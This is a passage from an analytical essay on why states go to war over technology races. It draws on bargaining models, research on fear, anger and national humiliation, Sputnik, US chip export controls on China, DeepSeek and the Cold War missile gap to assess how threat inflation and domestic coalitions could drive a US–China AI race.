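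Audience costs might in principle solve the commitment problem behind preventive war. In the steep version of the two-period example, the declining state A attacks because war is worth 1.3 to it and peace at most 1.2. Suppose B's leader publicly promises not to use force tomorrow and would lose 0.15 at home for breaking the promise. This makes fighting less attractive to him, so A can keep an extra 0.15 of tomorrow's prize. Peace is now worth up to 1.35 to A, so it does not attack. Any penalty above 0.1 would be enough.

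The evidence that publics would punish a leader for breaking a promise to stay out of a conflict is poor. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (2015), which Jack Levy co-wrote, argued that citizens who value consistency should impose this penalty, and its experiment supported the argument. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (2022), a replication from 2021 that had not been peer-reviewed when it appeared, found the usual penalty for abandoning a threat. But citizens supported a leader who broke a promise to stay out no less than one who behaved consistently. If the same holds for AI, a state that expects to pull ahead can use its public to make its threats more believable than its promises of restraint, even though a declining rival most needs to trust the promises.

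## Studies of fear, anger and national humiliation

The bargaining model works the same way whether voters punish a leader's empty threat out of calculation or annoyance. Emotions matter more when they change what a leader believes about the odds or wants from a war. Fear makes dangers look larger, which can be a reason for caution or for striking before things get worse, while anger makes them look smaller and creates a wish to punish. Humiliation creates a wish to restore the country's standing, sometimes at the expense of a country that had no part in the humiliation.

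The table shows how fear and anger could change the decision of A's leader in the milder version of the two-period example, where war costs each side 0.1.

| A's leader | Odds he expects, today and tomorrow | Value of war today | Most that peace can give | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.7, then 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | Peace is possible |
| Afraid of the rival's growth | 0.7, then 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | A attacks |
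| Also afraid that an attack would fail | 0.6, then 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | Peace is possible |
| Angry, so more confident in both periods | 0.8, then 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | Peace is possible |
| Also values punishing the rival at 0.15 | 0.8, then 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.6 | A attacks |

The angry leader's extra confidence and his wish to punish are together enough to start this war, though neither would be enough alone. A frightened leader's choice depends on whether he is thinking about the danger of the rival's growth or the danger of a failed attack. We therefore can't infer whether he would attack from an experiment showing that fear raises perceived risk.

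### Fear and anger after September 2001

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner proposed in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) that fear and anger have opposite effects on how people judge risk, because angry people feel certain and in control while frightened people do not. In their studies, fearful people made pessimistic estimates and cautious choices, while angry people made optimistic estimates and took more risks. The angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people.

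Lerner and three colleagues tested the idea on a national sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88 soon after the attacks of September 11 (*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, 2003). *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) explains that respondents answered at home through their television sets in November 2001, estimating the chance of events such as being injured in an attack within 12 months. The researchers used news coverage to make some respondents afraid and others angry. They say they chose the video clips through pilot tests, in an account reproduced in Schneier's *Security Perception* (2008).

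Fear raised people's estimates of risk and led them to plan more precautions, while anger had the opposite effects. People who were fearful or angry before the experiment showed the same pattern. Men were less pessimistic than women, and differences in emotion explained 60 to 80 per cent of that gap. ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) reports that angry people also supported tougher policies than fearful people.

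Everyone's estimates of the risk were high. According to The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003), respondents put their own chance of being directly affected by an attack within a year at 20 per cent, and the average American's at 48 per cent. For a representative sample, the two averages cannot both be right, and even the lower one implied that more than 50 million people would be directly affected.

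The researchers repeated the experiment a year later with part of the sample and got the same result. Baruch Fischhoff, who led the follow-up, warned in Medical News Today (2005) that people who let themselves become angry may overestimate the chances that anti-terror programmes will succeed. In *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism*, Small, Lerner and Fischhoff found that angry respondents offered more causes for the attacks than sad respondents. An angry public may therefore be quicker to settle on an explanation, and attribution bias would affect which explanation it chooses.

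The national experiment had no emotionally neutral group, so the difference between frightened and angry people could have come mostly from fear. In *Bush v. Bin Laden*, Mandel and Vartanian (2010) included a neutral group in an experiment with 120 Toronto students. Some watched a frightening scene from *The Silence of the Lambs*, some an infuriating one from *My Bodyguard*, and the rest abstract shapes. The films produced the intended emotions but did not change how threatening the students found George W. Bush or Osama bin Laden. Their judgments depended more on how they felt about each man. With about 40 students per film, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

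Larger studies support the claim about fear better than the claim about anger. *The Influence of Fear on Risk Taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 68 samples with 9,544 participants and found that fear went with higher estimates of risk and less risky choices. The average correlation was small to moderate, at 0.22, and results varied widely between studies. *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendic and Feldman, 2025) repeated three of Lerner and Keltner's studies with 780 Americans. It confirmed the predicted pattern for optimism in general and about ambiguous events, but not for optimism about bad events or for willingness to take risks. The prediction that alarm about a rival's AI would raise officials' estimates of the danger is therefore fairly well supported, but there is much less support for the prediction that angry officials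 would gamble on an attack.

### Provocation and the wish to punish

Psychologists often study provocation with a reaction-time contest that Stuart Taylor introduced in 1967. The winner of each round chooses the strength of an electric shock for the loser. The experimenter secretly controls the opponent's choices. Participants generally send stronger shocks when they receive stronger ones, which could reflect anger or an attempt to make the opponent stop.

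A 2002 experiment by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter removed the second motive. Players contributed to a common fund and could then pay to reduce the earnings of anyone who had contributed little. The researchers reshuffled the groups so that nobody met the same person twice, so players who punished someone could not profit from that person's better behaviour later. Most players punished somebody anyway, and players said they would feel angry at people who contributed little. The sums were tiny compared with the costs of war, but the result shows that people will pay for punishment that brings them no future gain.

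Governments that try to coerce a rival may strengthen its resolve instead. Allan Dafoe, Sophia Hatz and Baobao Zhang showed that an attack can have this effect on the victim, using survey experiments about a clash between the United States and China. If state A sabotages state B to show its strength, B might therefore give less weight to the costs of conflict and concede less. Mutual assured AI malfunction depends on sabotage making B more willing to concede.

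Lerner's explanation, in an interview on the Ohio public radio station WVXU (2015), is that angry people feel "they themselves will prevail or they will be the exception". Such confidence would make retaliation more likely when it is least wise. The feeling probably weakens over weeks of deliberation, unless leaders or events keep renewing it.

### Humiliated great powers

Humiliation is anger at an undeserved loss of standing, combined with a feeling of powerlessness. Barnhart (2020) argues in *The Consequences of Humiliation* that humiliated states become more aggressive to restore their image in their own eyes and in others'. They attempt more conquests, intervene more often and are more likely to pursue advanced weapons than other states in similar situations.

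Barnhart's main statistical test, published in 2017, used territorial changes between 1816 and 2000. She treated the involuntary loss of territory as a humiliating event and checked whether great powers that suffered one later tried to take territory by force. They were more likely to do so, especially against third parties, and they rarely took direct revenge. She argues that a great power has a lot to lose from a second humiliation, so it chooses a weaker opponent.

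Kassab, in *Prestige, Humiliation and Saving Face*, reports that humiliation makes aggression 84 per cent more likely. This is a relative increase, so if a great power had a 5 per cent chance of attempting a conquest in some period, humiliation would raise it to about 9 per cent.

Barnhart also studied the start of the European scramble for Africa. An ISSF review of that work describes the following cases.

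| Expansion | Earlier humiliation | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| France takes Tunisia, 1881 | Defeat by Germany, 1870–71 | Ten years |
| France expands into Congo, 1882 | A setback at Britain's hands, 1882 | Months |
| Germany takes Cameroon, Togo and Angra Pequeña, 1884 | Its treatment by Britain, 1883–84 | A year or less |

France was too weak to take revenge on Germany in 1881, so its choice of Tunisia fits the theory. But France also had a more ordinary motive, to keep Italy out of Tunisia, and Bismarck had encouraged the French to take it, hoping they would think less about Alsace-Lorraine. He evidently thought that compensation elsewhere could soften a humiliation, but a chance to expand with German approval would also have attracted a government that was only calculating its interests.

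The long delay in the Tunisian case is harder to explain by the kind of emotion the experiments measure, which they record within minutes of a film clip. Barnhart thinks the effects of humiliation can last for decades or even centuries, partly because leaders have domestic reasons to evoke it. Majeed, in *Does national humiliation explain why wars break out?*, similarly describes national humiliation as a story as well as a feeling. This makes the theory plausible but hard to refute, since almost every great power has some humiliation in its past. Several scholars in *Roundtable XXIII-48* (Parent, Powers and colleagues, 2022) noted that many people had called the American withdrawal from Afghanistan a humiliating defeat. To test the theory fairly, researchers would have to decide whether the withdrawal counted as a humiliation, and how long its effects should last, before seeing what the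 United States did next.

### Status and the rationalist reply

Renshon (2016), in *Status Deficits and War*, studied states whose standing is lower than they think they deserve. He estimated each state's standing from the pattern of diplomatic missions it received, and compared this with the standing it could expect given its capabilities. A state that ranked third in capabilities but ninth in diplomatic recognition would have a large deficit. States with larger deficits were more likely to start military disputes and wars. A state's standing within its own peer group mattered more than its standing in the whole world.

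Isolation can also result from aggression, because governments may withdraw diplomats from a state they already expect to cause trouble. The statistical link therefore does not prove that dissatisfaction came first.

Renshon also found that states that start a conflict and win tend to gain standing in the following years. This supports the rationalist reply that leaders may fight for standing because it is useful. *Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth 2014) treats status and reputation together, and a state with either can expect others to defer to it without a fight. Suppose that a state would lose 0.2 by fighting a small war and gain territory worth 0.05. The territory alone would not justify the war, but if victory led other states to concede an extra 0.03 in each of the next ten disputes, the total gain would be 0.35.

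Observers can distinguish a leader who wants status for its practical benefits from one who feels humiliated only when the two motives lead to different actions. A leader who wants the benefits needs an audience, so he has little reason to take revenge secretly. He should give up if his losses grow, and accept any substitute that brings the same deference. A humiliated leader should care who insulted him and whether they apologise, even when neither affects his material interests. He should also react more strongly to an insulting restriction than to an equally harmful one that is politely worded. Private records are better evidence of motive than speeches, since a leader who does not feel humiliated can still gain by acting outraged.

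Renshon ran a separate experiment with political and military leaders, who are closer to the people who make decisions about war than the participants in most of this research. Those who feared losing status were more inclined to keep putting money into a failing investment, although a sense of power protected some of them from this mistake. The decision concerned money, but the finding suggests that concern for status can lead to bad decisions as well as calculated ones.

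### Sputnik, 1957

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on the type of rocket it had tested as an intercontinental missile that August. Early polls and interviews found concern and bruised pride among Americans more often than panic. Politicians and the press used the strongest language. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat, called for a week of "shame and danger".

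President Eisenhower told reporters on October 9, 1957, that Sputnik had not raised his apprehensions "one iota". White House records suggest that he meant it. The day before, Donald Quarles, his deputy secretary of defence, had told him that the Soviets had done the United States a favour by setting a precedent for flying satellites over other countries, which America's planned spy satellites would have to do. An aide told Lyndon Johnson, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, that the issue could unite their party and make him president.

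Within a year, the government had created the Advanced Research Projects Agency and NASA, and Congress had passed the National Defense Education Act to pay for the teaching of science and languages. Missile spending also rose, and Eisenhower faced growing pressure over what his critics called a missile gap.

Interest explains much of the American reaction to Sputnik. A rocket that could orbit a satellite could also carry a warhead to America, which was reason enough to spend more on missiles and research. Supporters of federal aid to education had wanted it for years and used Sputnik to get it through Congress. Pride better explains the hurry to match the Soviets in public. Officials turned a planned test of the Vanguard rocket into a widely publicised attempt to orbit a satellite, and in December the rocket exploded on the launch pad in front of television cameras. But prestige also had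 some material value, because Washington needed its allies, and polls for the US Information Agency found that Western Europeans now thought more highly of Soviet science.

Sputnik is therefore poor evidence that fear leads to attack, because the best-informed man in the government was one of the calmest and the public's alarm led to more competition.

### Chip controls and the century of humiliation

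Chinese schools and official museums teach that foreign powers humiliated China from the start of the First Opium War in 1839 until the Communist victory in 1949. The party emphasized this "century of humiliation" much more after 1989, when it needed new sources of popular support. The October 2022 American controls on advanced chips fit the story easily, since a foreign power was again deciding how far China could develop.

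Social media offers some evidence of public feeling in China. When Huawei released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip in August 2023, during a visit by the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, users celebrated with mocking pictures of her advertising it. But censors shape what remains online, so the reaction may not be typical. There is almost no public evidence of what Xi Jinping and his colleagues felt.

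China's actions look fairly calculated. Its immediate response to the American chip controls in 2022 was mild and included a complaint to the World Trade Organization. It later took stronger measures where it had leverage. It began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium in 2023, and banned shipments of both metals and antimony to the United States in December 2024, after Washington had widened the chip controls. The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that export controls on minerals helped to force Washington to back down in the trade war of 2025, and that China suspended the ban after the two presidents agreed a truce.

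The strongest evidence that humiliation matters concerns the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes how Washington stopped its export in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then said on television that China was not getting America's best chips, or even its third best, and that the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. The Financial Times reported that senior Chinese officials found his remarks insulting and that regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip. If the Chinese government had only wanted computing power, it would have let companies buy the chip freely.

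But China's restrictions outlasted the insult. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, and the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case the next month. Beijing still limited imports because it wanted to depend less on American technology, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* (2026). By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and Nvidia had stopped shipping them to China. A long-term interest in self-reliance therefore explains the policy better than resentment of one remark, although memories of foreign domination may be part of why leaders value self-reliance so highly.

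Chinese companies' interests differed from their government's. *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that, according to a congressional committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, Alibaba and ByteDance had suggested changes to Washington's planned conditions for the chip sales. The committee had also revealed that Washington approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026.

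On November 16, 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced a rule against renting Chinese companies access to advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate that such access supplied 24 per cent of China's AI computing power. Companies already renting out such access had 90 days to obtain a licence or drop their Chinese customers. The rule also tightened chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries.

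The timing of the US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors was insulting, and Trump seems to have recognised the danger. Asked that Monday how hard to press Beijing, he said he did not think "you want to insult China just before you get there", according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. In the remarks printed in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), its spokesperson complained about trade rules, supply chains and broken understandings, but did not mention historical humiliation.

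CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Xi then welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had never done for another foreign leader. China's account of the meeting did not mention chips. On November 24 Beijing extended the suspension of its minerals ban until late January. An economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* gave an explanation that does not depend on emotion: Trump was China's best hope of stopping further controls, and reimposing restrictions on rare earths would have destroyed the truce.

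This episode counts against the simplest version of the humiliation theory, in which an insult quickly produces retaliation. It counts less against Barnhart's version, which allows for retaliation after long delays and against weaker targets. China's heavy pressure on Japan from November 2025 is not good evidence of displaced anger over chips, because that dispute began with the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan. If China retaliates once it can make enough advanced chips itself, that will fit both theories. They differ when retaliation brings no concession, because a humiliated leader should still retaliate, while a calculating one should have little reason left to do so.

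### DeepSeek, January 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model on January 20, 2025. R1 performed close to the best American models on several tests, and DeepSeek had claimed a very low training cost for the model it was built on. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell by 17 per cent in a day, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value. The venture investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry, though he also welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI.

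The share price measures the reaction most precisely, but it does not measure fear of China. Investors had learned that companies might need fewer chips than expected, which would lower a chipmaker's value even in a calm market. The next day the shares rose by about half the percentage they had lost, which suggests that some investors had overreacted or that they disagreed about what the news meant. Politicians' statements are even weaker evidence, because alarm helped some politicians promote policies they already favoured, and technology companies soon used it in their lobbying.

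Some policies from those weeks cannot have been responses to the shock. Trump announced Stargate on January 21 and signed his order on American dominance in AI on January 23, before the market fell. The quickest responses were narrow. Texas and several other states banned DeepSeek from government devices, an easy precaution against sending data to China. Senator Josh Hawley proposed cutting off almost all AI trade and research with China, but Congress did not pass his bill.

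Federal chip policy then changed direction repeatedly. The administration stopped H20 exports in April, shelved a Biden-era chip export rule in May, allowed H20 exports again in July and approved H200 exports in December. Lasting fear of Chinese AI would have led to steadier restrictions. The tariff war, China's control of rare earths and Nvidia's lobbying explain the reversals better, because each gave the administration a reason to relax controls while Chinese models were still improving. Fear may have contributed to the April halt, but the trade war was at its height that month, and nobody has published the internal records that could show which mattered more.

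## Historical studies of exaggerated threats and expansionist coalitions

Some of the politicians and companies that raised the alarm about DeepSeek were promoting policies they already wanted. Such groups can rarely set government policy alone, so they need allies. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder argued that such coalitions explain why great powers keep expanding after expansion has begun to harm them. He compared Germany before the First World War, Japan between the wars, Victorian Britain, the Soviet Union after 1945 and the United States during the Cold War.

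### How groups trade support for expansion

Expansion tends to bring smaller gains as it continues, because a state takes the easiest and most valuable places first and its neighbours begin to ally against it. Taxpayers and soldiers bear most of the burden, but each loses too little from any one programme to organise against it. The gains go to a few groups that care intensely about their own programme but lack the votes to get it alone.

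In this example, shipbuilders want a fleet, landowners want a tariff and traders want a colony.

| | Shipbuilders | Landowners | Traders | Everyone else | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet | +5 | -1 | -1 | -6 | -3 |
| Tariff | -1 | +5 | -1 | -6 | -3 |
| Colony | -1 | -1 | +5 | -6 | -3 |
| All three | +3 | +3 | +3 | -18 | -9 |

If the country decided on each programme separately, everyone except its sponsor would oppose it. With logrolling, each group supports the other two programmes in return for its own. Each group then gains 3, and the country loses 9.

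The bargain can even harm its own members. Suppose any two of the programmes together provoke foreign rivals into an alliance that leaves each group worse off by another 4. Each group then ends up with -1, so all three would have done better with no programmes. But a group that gave up its programme while the others kept theirs would end up with -6, so no group wants to give up its programme first.

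The groups can hardly tell voters that they are trading favours, so they say that national security requires expansion. Wikisum's *Snyder*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, lists the arguments that Snyder called myths. They include the claims that every conquest adds strength while a single loss will lead to many more, like falling dominoes, that whoever attacks first has a large advantage, and that rivals are "paper tigers" who will give way to threats.

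In the bargaining model, these myths make war seem more attractive relative to peace. In the milder version of the two-period example, war today is worth 1.3 to A and peace is worth up to 1.5. Suppose that faith in the offensive raises A's estimate of its chance of winning a war today from 0.7 to 0.8, and fear of a domino effect lowers its estimate for tomorrow from 0.4 to 0.3. War then seems worth 1.5 and peace at most 1.4, so A attacks. With either mistake alone, peace would still seem at least as good as war.

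In time, some members of the coalition come to believe the myths, as do voters and officials who have heard them for years. Supporters may then prevent leaders who know better from retreating. This makes Snyder's mechanism hard to distinguish from ordinary misperception, because a sincere error may have begun as a deliberate effort to win support. Snyder argued that overexpansion has failed so plainly in the past that leaders who draw expansionist lessons from history must be choosing them. He also claimed that states expand too much far more often than too little, but it is unclear how anyone could test that.

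### Wilhelmine Germany

In a passage quoted in the blog post *Quote of the day* (2013), Snyder traced German expansionism to the country's late industrialisation. Banks financed the abrupt growth of heavy industry, and cartels limited competition. Economic power was concentrated among a few owners who could not easily move their investments. Mass political movements also emerged before a liberal middle class had transformed the political system.

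From the late 1890s, the German navy and heavy industry wanted battleships, and Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz won passage of navy laws in 1898 and 1900 to pay for them. The great landowners of eastern Prussia had little use for a fleet, but they wanted protection from cheap foreign grain, and parliament raised grain tariffs in 1902. The fleet alarmed Britain, and the tariffs hurt Russia, a major grain exporter. By 1907 Britain had settled its main colonial disputes with both France and Russia, and Germans were complaining of encirclement. A government with a single set of aims might have quarreled with only Britain or Russia at a time, but the coalition behind the fleet and the tariffs could not drop either policy without losing a member.

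Historians have raised several objections to this account, which goes back to Eckart Kehr's work around 1930. Geoff Eley argued that nationalist associations such as the Navy League were not simply tools of the elite, since many of their middle-class members attacked the government for being too timid. The navy laws also passed with the votes of the Catholic Centre Party, which represented neither heavy industry nor the Prussian landowners. France and Russia had formed their alliance by 1894, before Tirpitz's fleet existed. In the last years before the war, the government shifted its priority from the navy to the army, largely because it feared Russia's growing strength. The coalition therefore explains Germany's quarrel with Britain better than the decisions of July 1914, which the ordinary preventive motive may be enough to explain.

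### What restrains a coalition

Snyder thought the danger of overexpansion was greatest where a few concentrated interests share power, as in Germany and interwar Japan. In a democracy, the people who bear the burdens of expansion can vote against it, and open debate should expose bad arguments. A unified leadership can also restrain the groups beneath it because it has to answer for all the burdens of expansion, although a single dictator may have illusions of his own.

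Kaufmann (2004) argues in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* that democratic debate failed to provide this protection before the invasion of Iraq. In 2000, Condoleezza Rice, soon to be national security adviser, had written that Iraq could never use weapons of mass destruction because doing so would bring "national obliteration". After the September 2001 attacks, the administration presented Saddam Hussein as a madman whom nobody could deter. It publicised intelligence that supported its case, suppressed the rest and benefited from the authority of the presidency, while the press, independent experts and the opposition failed to check it. Kaufmann also blames the crisis atmosphere after the attacks, but he considers the other causes permanent features of American politics. He accepts that one case cannot show how often those causes will produce the same result.

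### The missile gap

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater or more certain than the available evidence supports. According to a Cato Institute chapter, this need not involve lying, since a speaker can dwell on the worst case. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) distinguishes deliberate inflation from genuine emphasis on a threat to win political support. Many Americans' fear of a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in long-range missiles, between 1957 and 1961 involved both honest mistakes and useful exaggeration.

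In December 1957, two months after Sputnik, American analysts estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) ready between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). They had almost no evidence about Soviet missile production or bases. By February 1960 they had lowered their forecast for mid-1961 to between 140 and 200 launchers. According to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a once-secret CIA history, the Soviets actually had four launchers in mid-1961 and 91 in mid-1963.

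| Date of forecast | CIA director or majority | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 | About 350 |
| August 1960 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |

All of these forecasts were too high, but the Air Force's were always the highest and the Army's and Navy's the lowest. Competition for money would produce this pattern. Forecasts of a large Soviet missile force strengthened the Air Force's case for more missiles and bombers, which the other services might have had to pay for. Parkinson and Potter report 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate and think these footnotes supported the short-term interests of the individual services. The Army and Navy had an interest in low figures, so the fact that their forecasts were more accurate does not show that they were impartial.

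Analysts kept failing to find evidence of a large Soviet missile programme. Expert advisers had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet missile tests by July 1959, but by August they had seen only 15 and concluded that the programme was "deliberate" rather than a crash effort. A working group then examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. CIA analysts calculated from American experience that 500 missiles might require as many as 500,000 construction workers, who should have left traces. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence. That was possible, because U-2 spy planes had not covered large parts of the Soviet Union, and their flights over it ended after the Soviets shot one down in May 1960.

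Air Force generals who publicly challenged President Eisenhower's defence policy found allies in Democratic senators, including Stuart Symington, Henry Jackson, Lyndon Johnson and John F. Kennedy. In January 1960, Johnson's committees asked the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, why the forecasts of Soviet missile numbers had changed. The previous defence secretary had said that the Soviets "could have" three times as many missiles as the United States. His successor said there was no gap, because analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. The new method was better, but sceptical senators suspected that the administration had adopted it to suit its policy. Here the opposition benefited from alarm while the executive was relatively calm, the reverse of the debate over Iraq. Competition between parties therefore does not reliably correct exaggeration,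 particularly when the government cannot reveal its best evidence.

Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. The historian Christopher Preble argues that Kennedy largely owed his victory to fears of Soviet superiority, though almost any issue might have been decisive in such a close election. It is unclear how far Kennedy believed his own claims. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, suggests comparing his speeches before and after an intelligence briefing that year, but notes that real uncertainty continued until late 1961. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, benefited too. In February 1959 he boasted that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and in June CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact.

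The first American spy satellite to return usable photographs of the Soviet Union flew in August 1960. Photographs from June and July 1961 showed two ICBM complexes, and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and Britain, had reported that the programme was practically nonexistent. In September 1961 analysts cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to 10 to 25 launchers. The first Soviet ICBMs were huge and used fuel that could not stay in the missile for long, and analysts later concluded that the Soviets had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of them and wait for better models.

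Bad assumptions explain much of the analysts' error. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) blames mirror-imaging, in which analysts expect a rival to do what their own country would do. In 1955, American analysts forecast that the Soviet Union would have nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960, but it never built a fleet that large. British analysts made more accurate forecasts about ICBMs from much the same raw intelligence. Service interests better explain why American agencies disagreed with each other than why even their lowest forecasts were too high.

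### Why the build-up continued

Within months of taking office, Kennedy won two additions to the defence budget that together raised it by more than 15 per cent. By late 1961, the United States had about 40 ICBMs and the Soviet Union had four. The United States nevertheless went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

Part of this expansion was prudent. The early American missiles and bomber bases were vulnerable to attack, while Minuteman missiles sat in hardened silos. The Soviets were also developing better ICBMs, and Penkovsky had warned that they would eventually have many. But politics also influenced the number of missiles. The journalist David Halberstam reported that when White House aides argued for about half as many, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, agreed with their analysis but said 950 was the fewest he could take to Congress.

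Belfield (2022) argues in *Are you really in a race?* that secrecy sustained the myth of the missile gap and the motive for the build-up. That may be true of the years before 1961. But a newspaper column revealed the main finding of the September 1961 intelligence estimate within four days, and a senior Pentagon official publicly described American superiority in October. The build-up continued anyway, so ignorance cannot be the main reason for it. By then the programmes had contractors, commanders and members of Congress to defend them.

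The episode supports Snyder's account of how alarm leads to arms buildups, but it is much weaker evidence that alarm causes war. Groups that profit from preparing for a conflict may lose a lot if it happens.

### Scientists who kept racing

Belfield compares the missile gap with the Manhattan Project. Many of the project's scientists joined because they feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. In June 1942, however, Germany decided against a full-scale programme. Its officials and physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and its industry was short of labour and raw materials.

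By late 1944, scientists at Los Alamos were reasonably sure that Germany had no bomb project to beat. Joseph Rotblat resigned, and Belfield reports that no other scientist did. Rotblat later recalled that some colleagues were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers. A project can therefore outlast the threat that justified it without a coalition of industries behind it, simply because the people involved have acquired new reasons to finish it.

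Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to begin, given what they knew. His claim that they sped up the arrival of nuclear weapons by perhaps a decade is speculative, since nobody can know what governments would otherwise have done after the war.

A mistaken race can also start in an autocracy. The Soviet Union assumed in the 1970s that the United States would cheat on the treaty banning biological weapons, and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States had in fact ended its own programme.

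### Threats that governments underestimated

American analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb much later than it came, as Steury (2005) describes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*. In October 1946 they forecast a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1950 was the earliest date and mid-1953 the most likely. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, and the Soviets tested a bomb five days later. The National Security Archive reports that one office repeated the 1953 date again three days before President Truman announced the test.

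The analysts relied on pre-war geological surveys showing that the Soviets lacked good uranium ore, and thought that Western export controls were holding them back. A source at a chemical plant in eastern Germany reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union, when total American production was 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of this purity is useful for extracting uranium metal, and the shipments implied that the Soviets had far more uranium than the surveys indicated, but the analysts trusted the surveys. A government that restricts a rival's access to AI chips could make a similar mistake if it assumes that its controls are working.

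The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* reports that the timing of the first Soviet thermonuclear test, in August 1953, was another surprise. Albert Wohlstetter (1974) complained of a "myth of invariable overestimation" and argued that the United States underestimated Soviet missile and bomber deployments for far longer than the three years or so in which it expected a missile gap. He had been a prominent voice of alarm at RAND in the 1950s and had a reputation to defend, but his point about the choice of period is sound, since a study covering 1957 to 1961 will find exaggeration and one covering 1946 to 1949 will find complacency.

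### Hindsight and tests for inflation

Exaggerated threats can seem more common than they are, even if analysts are right on average. Suppose several rivals will each build 100 missiles, and estimates are equally likely to be 50, 100 or 150. If a government starts a costly build-up only when the estimate is 150, every build-up that historians study will have followed an overestimate. An essay from the Cato Institute claims that every threat Americans came to accept as significant in recent decades was then unwisely inflated. That pattern is hard to interpret without also examining the threats Americans dismissed.

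Hindsight adds a separate distortion. A defence that costs 1 and removes a 10 per cent chance of losing 20 is worth buying, but nine times out of ten it will look like a waste afterwards. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) accordingly warns against alarmist voices while accepting that some sprints for new military technologies are justified.

Kaufmann offers four signs that a government has gone beyond ordinary caution:

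- It makes claims that disinterested experts would not find plausible.
- It assumes the worst on many questions that have little to do with each other.
- It demands less proof for alarming intelligence than for reassuring intelligence.
- It argues in a circle, as when American officials cited Iraq's hostile aims as evidence of weapons and the weapons as evidence of hostile aims.

The CIA's missile forecasts do fairly well by these standards, because analysts lowered them as tests and launch sites failed to appear. The Air Force does worse, because it raised its forecast for mid-1963 from 640 to 700 missiles in the six months when the working group was finding almost nothing, and it still dissented in September 1961. An official who decides that a rival with no new data centre must be hiding one would be reasoning in a similar way, although the gaps in U-2 coverage in 1960 gave the Air Force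 a better excuse than that official would have.

These four signs are evidence of bad reasoning but not of its motive, since a sincere official with attribution bias could show all of them. A lasting match between each agency's forecasts and what it wants to buy, as with the three American services, is better evidence of self-interest.

Prudent planners also distinguish the worst case from the likely one, which matters most when the proposed response is an attack. Suppose the leader of the declining state in the two-period example thinks his odds have a 90 per cent chance of falling to 0.4 and a 10 per cent chance of falling to 0.1. On average, peace is worth up to 1.47 to him and war only 1.3. The danger may justify spending on defence, but he would attack only if he treated the worst case as certain.

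## Technology firms, security agencies and the AI race since 2017

Snyder studied most of his coalitions long afterwards, when historians could read the participants' letters. The American coalition behind an AI race with China is still active and most of its private records are secret, so a test of his theory must rely on contracts, campaign accounts and public statements. If the theory fits, groups with different aims should cite the same foreign threat, support each other's programmes and resist restraint.

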